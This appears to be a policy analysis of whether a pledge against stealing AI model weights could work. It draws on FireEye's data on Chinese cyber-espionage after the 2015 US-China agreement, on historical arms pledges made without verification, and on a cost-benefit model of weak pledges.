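It can be hard to tell which company stolen files were meant for, even when the files are plainly commercial. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking several companies, including an American subsidiary of the solar-panel maker SolarWorld. The indictment implied that the officers had passed the files to one or more Chinese exporters of solar products. About 400 firms fit that description, according to an expert quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016).

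Because AI models have military as well as civilian uses, this exemption would allow much of the theft that a pledge about AI is meant to prevent. Even if a company in the thief's country later received a copy of a stolen model, the government could say it had not intended this when the model was stolen. Prosecutors could not prove what Linwei Ding intended when he copied Google's files, and a government's intentions would be even harder to prove.

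The line also became less clear after 2015. Burke notes that the Trump administration began to treat economic security as part of national security in its China policy, which gave Chinese officials a ready justification for doing the same.

### What FireEye counted

FireEye's June 2016 report is the main evidence on what happened to Chinese hacking. The company reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It drew on investigations by Mandiant, which it then owned, and on data from its security products and the networks it monitored. Between February 2013 and May 2016, it identified 262 compromises (successful remote entries into a victim's network), 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

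FireEye published its monthly figures as a graph, and the people who quoted it read slightly different values from it. The table combines readings by Segal, MIT Technology Review and Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

| Month | Active compromises | Reading by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Segal |
| September 2013 | Just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | Dark Reading |
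| July 2015 | 40 | Dark Reading |
| Start of September 2015 | 10 | MIT Technology Review |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Dark Reading |

These figures must include intrusions that began in earlier months, because 262 compromises over 40 months averages fewer than seven new ones a month, yet the graph rises above 70. An intruder who stayed for a year would appear in about 12 monthly counts. The count could therefore fall because victims expelled intruders sooner, even if new break-ins were as common as before.

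FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. On the readings above, the number of active compromises fell by about two a month from April 2014 to July 2015, and then by about 30 over the summer before the presidents met. Only about five of the total drop of more than 65 came after the pledge. If the number had kept falling by two a month, it would have been about 36 in September 2015 instead of 10. The pledge can't have caused the faster decline that summer, because it hadn't been made yet.

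In *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Chua (2017) gives the pledge more credit. Chua examined FireEye's figures alongside those of Hackmageddon, a website that compiles public reports of attacks, and concluded that the agreement did much to accelerate the decline but was not a turning point. FireEye's figures support this conclusion only if "the agreement" includes the preparations for the summit.

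The last few months on the graph are the least reliable, because FireEye couldn't count intrusions that nobody had yet discovered. If the median time to discovery was four months, as Mandiant found for espionage in 2025, FireEye would have missed about half of the intrusions that began in early February 2016. That may explain part of the drop to fewer than five, but it can't explain much of the decline in 2014, because FireEye had well over a year to find intrusions from that period.

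The remaining activity doesn't clearly show that China broke its promise. FireEye saw 13 groups compromise companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, and described ten sets of intrusions. Some intruders stole passwords or packed up files, apparently to copy them out, but FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets leave any of these networks. In April and May 2016, for example, three groups broke into four firms involved in making semiconductors, but FireEye observed no theft. An analyst told CyberScoop that the hackers were trying to steal valuable intellectual property from semiconductor manufacturers. That is probably right, but the pledge forbade theft, so counting break-ins doesn't directly measure whether China kept it.

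### What others saw between 2015 and 2017

Security executives and government advisers thought China seemed to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). The executives' opinion deserves some weight because security companies usually profit from alarm. When FireEye announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about 10 per cent of its staff, its executives blamed the fall in Chinese hacking, though this was also a convenient excuse for disappointing business.

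American officials became cautiously more positive. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said after the announcement that he was "somewhat of a skeptic". In April 2016 Michael Rogers, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), testified that hacking from China had declined, and CIA director John Brennan later said his colleagues were finding fewer attacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy* reports that John Carlin of the Justice Department said in June that "there has been a change", but that people disagreed about how long it would last. Rogers and Brennan could draw on spies and intercepted messages as well as victims' alarms, so their agreement with FireEye is useful evidence, though not fully independent.

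Chinese hackers meanwhile seemed more active elsewhere. According to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, the security company Kaspersky reported a flurry of new espionage from late 2015 against Russian government agencies and technology firms, and against targets in India, Japan and South Korea. Segal adds that Kaspersky found Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* describes little economic espionage in the West after the agreement, but says it continued "unabated" in Asia.

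Russia, India, Japan and South Korea provide a comparison group, because China made them almost the same promise. In November 2015 the G20, which includes all four, adopted wording nearly identical to the US-China text. If the promise alone had restrained China, hacking of companies in those countries should have fallen too. The United States had also threatened sanctions, which may explain the difference. The comparison is rough, though, because much of the hacking in Asia and Russia was probably political or military, which the G20 text did not cover.

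### The accusations of 2018

By 2018 American officials were saying that the theft had resumed or never stopped. William Evanina, the head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, told reporters in July that the agreement had produced a "lull", according to Defense One (2018). *China backed off from hacking U.S. companies* (Johnson, 2018) describes researchers' reports of Chinese intrusions at companies in biomedicine, robotics, cloud computing and artificial intelligence. In November a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement.

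Evanina's own office, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, was more measured in writing. Its 2018 report, *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace*, found that Chinese activity was continuing "at lower volumes" than before September 2015. Most of the detected operations against American private industry targeted defence contractors with security clearances, or technology and communications firms whose products governments and companies use around the world. A government could plausibly attack either group for national security reasons. The report is therefore much stronger evidence that China was still hacking companies than that it had broken the pledge.

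The US Trade Representative reached a firmer conclusion. In March 2018, after a seven-month investigation of China's technology policies, it found that the Chinese government conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to obtain commercial secrets. In a November update, it said that China had not fundamentally changed its conduct. The administration used the investigation to justify tariffs, so the investigators were making a case against China as well as assessing the evidence.

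In November 2017, US prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble between 2011 and May 2017. The alleged purpose was commercial advantage and private gain, which fits the kind of theft the pledge forbids, but an indictment of a company's employees doesn't establish that the state supported them.

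The indictment of 20 December 2018 addressed that gap. Prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, alleged members of the hacking group APT10, and said the two had acted in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors also alleged that the group had broken into more than 45 technology companies and American government agencies and, from about 2014, into firms that manage other companies' computer systems, which gave it access to those firms' clients. Britain and other allies joined in the accusation, but no court has tested it.

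China's Foreign Ministry called the December charges fabricated and accused the United States of large-scale hacking. It had made similar denials in 2013, when Mandiant, a company FireEye later bought, publicly linked a Chinese army unit to the theft of corporate secrets. That year the American contractor Edward Snowden disclosed documents about US surveillance, and a Chinese state newspaper later said they showed American "hypocrisy and arrogance". In March 2014 newspapers reported, based on his documents, that the NSA had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei. American officials replied that they did not pass foreign companies' secrets to American ones. If that was true, the 2015 wording would have allowed the operation, which helps explain why China might see that wording as suiting the United States.

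### Why the count fell

The indictment of the five army officers in May 2014 fits the start of the decline well, since FireEye noticed a drop within months. Hackers and their superiors had also just learned that American investigators could identify individual officers. But the count fell slowly for the first year, so the indictment can't explain the sudden drop in 2015.

The threat of sanctions fits the summer of 2015 better. In April, Obama had signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies that profited from stolen trade secrets, and by late August the press reported that officials had begun preparing sanctions against China. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, a top Communist Party official, to negotiate before Xi's visit. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the threat seemed to have worked. Much of the decline in hacking apparently came before the press reports, though China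 may have known of the plans earlier.

FireEye suggested that China may have reduced its hacking before Xi's visit simply to avoid embarrassment. If so, intrusions should have risen again after he went home, but they had not by the following May. This is the best evidence that the pledge itself mattered, since it may have helped keep intrusions low once the immediate threat of sanctions had passed. But the pledge also gave China a way to avoid the sanctions, so the effects of the threat and the pledge can't be cleanly separated.

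Military reform could explain the slower decline before that summer. Xi was centralising control of the army and prosecuting officers who used state resources for private business, which probably included hacking for companies on the side. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told MIT Technology Review that China was living up to the agreement because it wanted to modernise the army and reduce corruption. If he is right, China gave up little by promising what Xi already wanted. However, the main reorganisation, which created the Strategic Support Force for cyber and space operations, came on 31 December 2015, after most of the decline. Reform alone also doesn't explain why hacking increased in Russia while it fell in the United States.

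The most worrying possibility is that China's hackers became harder to detect. Segal and Laskai suggest in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing may always have planned to move espionage from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. The Strategist adds that the ministry often exploited ambiguities in the agreement.

The number of intrusions FireEye observed is the actual number multiplied by the share it detected. Suppose it detected half of them at the peak, so that 70 observed intrusions meant 140 actual ones. If the actual number had stayed at 140, FireEye must have detected fewer than 4 per cent by May 2016, which is hard to believe. If the actual number had fallen by three-quarters, to 35, FireEye would have detected about 14 per cent, which is quite possible.

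The APT10 charges make at least some concealment likely, because the alleged break-ins at managed service providers began in about 2014, just as FireEye's count started to fall. The charges also show a weakness in counting compromised networks, because one break-in at a provider may expose dozens of clients.

I think indictments and military reform started the decline, the threat of sanctions accelerated it, and the pledge helped sustain it for a year or two, while an unknown share of the theft became harder to detect. The following data would test each explanation.

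| Explanation | Useful data |
|---|---|
| The pledge | Thefts of purely commercial secrets compared with thefts of military ones, before and after September 2015 |
| The threat of sanctions | Weekly counts for summer 2015, and Chinese orders from those weeks |
| The 2014 indictments | Activity of the accused unit compared with units that nobody had exposed |
| Military reform | Separate counts for army hackers, the Ministry of State Security and contractors |
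| Quieter methods | A new version of the 2016 graph that includes intrusions discovered since |

The last test would need no help from China, and FireEye's successors may already have the data for it. FireEye could also have published separate monthly figures for its 182 American and 80 foreign compromises. A fall only in the United States would have been evidence that American pressure or the pledge was responsible, and an equal fall everywhere would have suggested reform.

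The return of hacking is almost as hard to explain. Segal and Laskai think Chinese officials may have seen little reason to honour the agreement once the Trump administration was imposing tariffs and restricting Chinese investment anyway. This fits the deterrence calculation, since a threat works only if the other side can avoid the penalty by complying. Burke adds that Xi may have seen the commitment as a personal promise to Obama that lapsed when Obama left office.

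### How the commitment scores on the four tests

The commitment set no threshold of significance, so read literally, a single stolen trade secret violated it. But officials judged China mainly by the number of intrusions. Segal told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody had expected commercial espionage to disappear completely. In a later piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argued that the right measure was the effect on American economic interests, which nobody had measured.

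Detection worked better, as private firms found hundreds of intrusions and linked them to China without Chinese cooperation. They had much more trouble establishing the state's role, and FireEye doubted that all 72 groups received the same state direction or support. The 2015 wording also required proof of commercial intent, so an investigator who identified the right government might still be unable to show a violation.

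The commitment does poorly on timeliness. The Boyusec hackers allegedly worked until May 2017, about 20 months after the pledge, and were indicted six months later. More than three years after the summit, Joyce said publicly that China had gone beyond the agreement. Officials may have known much earlier, but even a six-month delay would usually be too long for AI.

The United States rarely stopped anyone from benefiting from stolen secrets. Indicted hackers who stayed in China were unlikely to face trial, and in late 2018 Segal and Laskai were still urging the government to use its power to sanction the companies that profited. The government came closest to passing Nitze's last test in October 2018, when the Commerce Department cut off exports of American technology to Fujian Jinhua over the alleged theft from Micron. Without American equipment, the company would struggle to make chips from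 any design, stolen or not. But prosecutors could not prove the company's guilt, and a judge later cleared it.

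## Arms pledges made with little or no verification

The 2015 commitment did badly on Nitze's four tests, yet Chinese hacking of American companies stayed low for a year or two afterward. A pledge might therefore be worth making even if it falls short of effective verification. Three older promises, none of which gave either side a right to inspect the other, help show when this is the case: the treaty banning biological weapons, the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958, and the withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons announced in 1991.

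### The biological weapons ban and the programme it did not stop

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty against them. Milton Leitenberg, who co-wrote the main history of the Soviet programme, says that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, but that American and Soviet negotiators removed both (Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The resulting Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. Its parties promise not to develop, make, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

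At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of them run by a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

Satellites could photograph these buildings, but a plant that grows germs for weapons can look much like one that grows them for vaccines. The best clue came in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin eventually admitted it was a laboratory accident, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

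Britain and the United States got much better evidence in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, according to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. The two governments protested privately in March 1990 and raised the matter as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. In September 1992 a Russian deputy foreign minister publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and said the work had continued until March of that year, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Strong evidence had therefore reached outsiders more than 14 years after the convention took effect, and an official admission came after about 17 years.

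Even then they could not confirm that the programme had ended. Russia agreed in 1992 to open its military laboratories, but talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996, and Leitenberg found three of the laboratories still closed in 2014. Suspicion is hard to settle because Russia has legitimate laboratories and expertise that it could also use for weapons, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

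*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this and other cases that AI agreements will probably need effective verification. The Soviet programme shows that a signature alone gives no assurance of compliance. It is weaker evidence that the convention did harm, because the United States had renounced its weapons before there was a treaty. The Soviet programme dated from 1928 and would probably have been much the same without the convention, and other countries would have had less basis for objecting to it.

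The lack of verification also made it hard for the United States to prove its own honesty. After 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret American biological weapons programme was continuing. This may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the United States was cheating, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. Under a no-theft pledge, American agencies would have just as much trouble convincing China that they were not stealing AI technology.

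### A pause in testing that ended overnight

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They signed no agreement to stop, and each said it would refrain on conditions it had chosen itself. Large breaches would have been easy to notice, since explosions in the atmosphere spread radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, but small underground explosions might have gone undetected.

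Iklé published "After Detection—What?" during this moratorium. Eight months later, on 30 August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. By the end of October it had set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded. The United States detected the resumption at once, but its readiness to test had declined during the pause, and it did not begin a large series of atmospheric tests in reply until April 1962. President Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place.

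The Soviet resumption was not exactly cheating, because President Eisenhower had announced in December 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though he promised notice before any test. In 1960 and 1961, American scientists ran about 35 secret experiments at Los Alamos with tiny nuclear yields, which officials did not count as weapons tests. The laboratory did not publish an account of them until 1987. The pause still prevented almost three years of large explosions and their fallout.

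### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and he challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later Gorbachev responded by promising to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships and multipurpose submarines (Arms Control Association, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*). Bush and Yeltsin announced further measures in January 1992. These promises were politically rather than legally binding, and neither side could verify them (Corin, *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*).

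The United States made large reductions quickly. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* reports that the total US nuclear stockpile, including weapons these promises did not cover, fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Moscow also moved thousands of warheads into storage, but outsiders could not count them or confirm how many it destroyed. In 2004 an American official said Russia had not entirely kept its promises. Russia replied that it had acted out of goodwill and had no obligation. More than 30 years after the announcements, outsiders still do not know how fully Russia kept its promises.

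Both governments had reasons to act even if the other did not. Sokov and Potter say in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow was especially worried about losing control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Bringing them back to Russia made Moscow safer whatever Washington did. The United States no longer wanted most of the weapons it gave up, so incomplete Russian compliance did it little harm. The withdrawals are a good argument for promising quickly, without waiting for inspectors, when both sides already want the result, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a state will give up something it wants.

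### Do states keep promises or choose easy ones?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states tend to keep their agreements. States spend years negotiating a treaty, so its terms usually suit their interests. Officials also lack the time to recalculate the advantages of every rule, and they follow rules by habit, so a colleague who proposes outright violation must work hard to persuade them. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this tendency, because a statistician would have to decide, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasion of Kuwait. They treat the tendency as a useful working assumption and think states rarely flout a treaty deliberately.

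They offer three more common explanations for apparent breaches, all of which could apply to AI theft:

- **Ambiguous terms.** Governments may honestly disagree about whether distillation is theft, or how much help amounts to "knowing support".
- **Limited capacity.** A government can order its own hackers to stop but may be unable to control every company and freelancer. Chayes and Chayes note that this excuse does not work for atmospheric nuclear tests, which only states conduct.
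- **Time needed to adjust.** On the day a pledge takes effect, intelligence officers may already have access to a developer's network and copies of its models. Negotiators would have to say whether they must give these up.

None of these would excuse a new operation by an intelligence service to copy a developer's weights. An official who spends months breaking into a company could hardly be doing so because he misunderstood a definition. The argument from bureaucratic habit is also weak for secret work, because lawyers and diplomats cannot insist on a rule if they do not know that someone is breaking it. Only a small group kept the Soviet biological programme going, and military officials routinely lied to the Politburo about it.

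Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply but think this shows little about promises in general, because states tend to make agreements they expect to keep. The paper illustrates the problem with a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse much less, and in a rival district that made no cuts. Finding about the same number, she might conclude that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

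The depth of cooperation is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger punishments. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

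The history of arms control is less clear-cut, but it supports the same conclusion. The 1979 SALT treaty allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so complying with it was fairly easy. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was stricter, and countries breached it many times. Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. Ambiguous wording explains some of these breaches, but probably not all, since navies know roughly how large their own ships are.

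Depth is hard to measure because it requires guessing what a state would otherwise have done. Downs and colleagues concede this, and they are unsure how to classify the deep weapons cuts agreed to as the Soviet system was collapsing. Even so, the three pledges in this section broadly fit their argument.

| Pledge | Asked of the United States | Asked of Moscow | Could outsiders see a breach? | What happened |
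|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons ban | Little, since it had already stopped | A great deal | Rarely | Moscow cheated in secret from the start |
| Testing moratorium | A great deal | A great deal | Yes, if it was large | It lasted almost three years, then Moscow openly resumed testing |
| 1991 withdrawals | Fairly little | Fairly little | Rarely | Both sides withdrew weapons, but Russia's follow-through is uncertain |

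Three cases are too few to prove a theory, but in the first two, the Soviet Union openly abandoned a promise when others would have seen the breach, and secretly broke one when they would not have. A no-theft pledge is closest to the biological weapons ban. The United States would give up little, since it says it does not steal for its companies, while a country that is behind in AI would give up a lot. A successful theft may also stay hidden for years.

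By this reasoning, the two governments would most easily keep a pledge to stop criminals and terrorists from obtaining model weights, because both already want to stop them. Such a pledge could be useful, but keeping it would be poor evidence that either government would stop its own spies from stealing AI technology.

### What a weak pledge can add

A pledge gives officials who oppose theft something to cite. An intelligence chief who wants to break into an AI company would have to explain why the operation is allowed, or ask a superior to break the country's word. In the 1980s, a legal unit in the American Defense Department reviewed proposed missile-defence tests against detailed internal rules meant to keep them within the ABM Treaty. A government could review cyber operations in the same way. This would do little to reassure the other side, though, because the rules would probably be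 secret, as the American ones were.

The pledge could also help officials outside the intelligence services oppose theft, such as trade ministers who fear sanctions. Chayes and Chayes observe that the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was not legally binding, helped inspire the movements that later overthrew authoritarian governments in Eastern Europe. But people in those movements could see how their governments treated them, whereas domestic opponents of AI theft would rarely know about individual thefts. Even a national leader may not be able to stop secret work, as Gorbachev and Yeltsin both failed to shut down the biological programme.

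Other countries may be more willing to join sanctions when they can point to a broken promise. Roberts argues that existing arms control treaties were essential to building support for harsh conditions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. He also found that countries lose interest when a violation does not threaten them. Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states did little about Iraq's. Allies without leading AI companies might likewise care little about the theft of an American model, unless the thief could use it to attack their networks.

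It is harder to judge how much a breach damages the violator's reputation. Chayes and Chayes say that building a missile defence in violation of the ABM Treaty would have provoked hostility "across the board", while building the same system without a treaty would have provoked a more limited response. Yet they note that the United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Breaking a promise probably does make a theft more damaging to the thief's reputation, but the victim may still have good reasons to maintain the relationship.

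Finally, a pledge gives the victim an agreed basis for complaint. This is useful if the accused government does not know what its contractors are doing, or wants a quiet way to stop. Complaining achieves little when the accused lies, as the 15 or so private appeals to Moscow in 1990 and 1991 showed. Governments can also complain without a pledge, so this benefit is small.

### What it can cost

The most serious danger is that the victim relaxes its defenses. AI developers have commercial reasons to dislike strict security, since it slows their researchers, and a pledge would give them an argument for delaying it. Officials might also reassign intelligence analysts. Kennedy's complaint about his scientists shows that readiness can decline even when nobody decides to reduce it.

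A weak pledge may also restrain only the honest side. The American government would have to stop any operation the pledge forbade, including one against a foreign developer whose models worried it, while a dishonest partner carried on. This would matter little if the pledge covered only commercial theft, which the United States says it does not commit, but much more if it covered spying on foreign AI for national defence.

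The concessions a country makes to get the pledge can be a larger loss than either of these. If the United States relaxed its chip export controls in return for a promise not to steal models, China could break the promise and keep the chips. China would then have both the stolen models and more computing power to run them.

### When the benefits outweigh the costs

These effects can go into a simple calculation. Let A be the victim's expected yearly loss from theft without a pledge. Suppose the pledge reduces the number of attempted thefts by a fraction r, but weaker defences raise each attempt's chance of success by a fraction u. Let K be the yearly cost of the victim's own restraint and of anything it gave up to get the pledge. Leaving out the diplomatic benefits, the pledge helps if

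A(1 − r)(1 + u) + K < A.

As an invented example, suppose a country's developers face ten serious theft attempts a year, 40 per cent of them succeed, and each success costs $100 million. The expected loss is $400 million a year. A pledge that prevents two of the ten attempts would reduce this to $320 million, saving $80 million.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds after the pledge | Expected loss | Change from having no pledge |
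|---|---|---|
| 40% (defences unchanged) | $320 million | $80 million better |
| 50% | $400 million | None |
| 60% | $480 million | $80 million worse |

A fairly small decline in security can therefore cancel the benefit. If K is zero, u must stay below r/(1 − r), which is 25 per cent in this example. A victim that believes the pledge has stopped most thefts, when it has stopped only a fifth, could easily let u exceed that.

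If the victim keeps its defences as strong as they would have been without the pledge, u is zero. Any reduction in attempts worth more than K is then a gain, and if the thief ignores the pledge completely, the victim loses only K. Keeping defences unchanged is therefore the most important condition for a weak pledge, and the victim can meet it without the other side's cooperation.

Keeping security spending at last year's level is not enough, because developers might have increased it without a pledge. A government could therefore set dated security targets before negotiations begin and hold companies to them afterwards. It could also compare how often staff catch hired hackers before and after the pledge. If the rate falls, or companies start deleting their logs sooner, the government should treat the pledge as a possible cause.

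The pledge must also give the thief a reason to hold back, or r will be zero. In terms of the deterrence inequality, it has to make a response more likely or more damaging to the thief, or give national leaders a reason to overrule their intelligence services. A promise with no plausible penalty may still work if the other government already wanted to stop, as with many of the 1991 withdrawals. Otherwise, Downs and colleagues would expect little from it.

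K should be low and, where possible, reversible. The victim could offer technical exchanges or regular meetings, which it can cancel, instead of chips, which it cannot take back. It should also say in advance that it may suspend these benefits on suspicion short of proof, so that it doesn't have to choose between ignoring a probable theft and abandoning the pledge. A fixed expiry date would also help, because officials who want to keep the pledge would have to argue that it had been useful instead of letting it continue by default.
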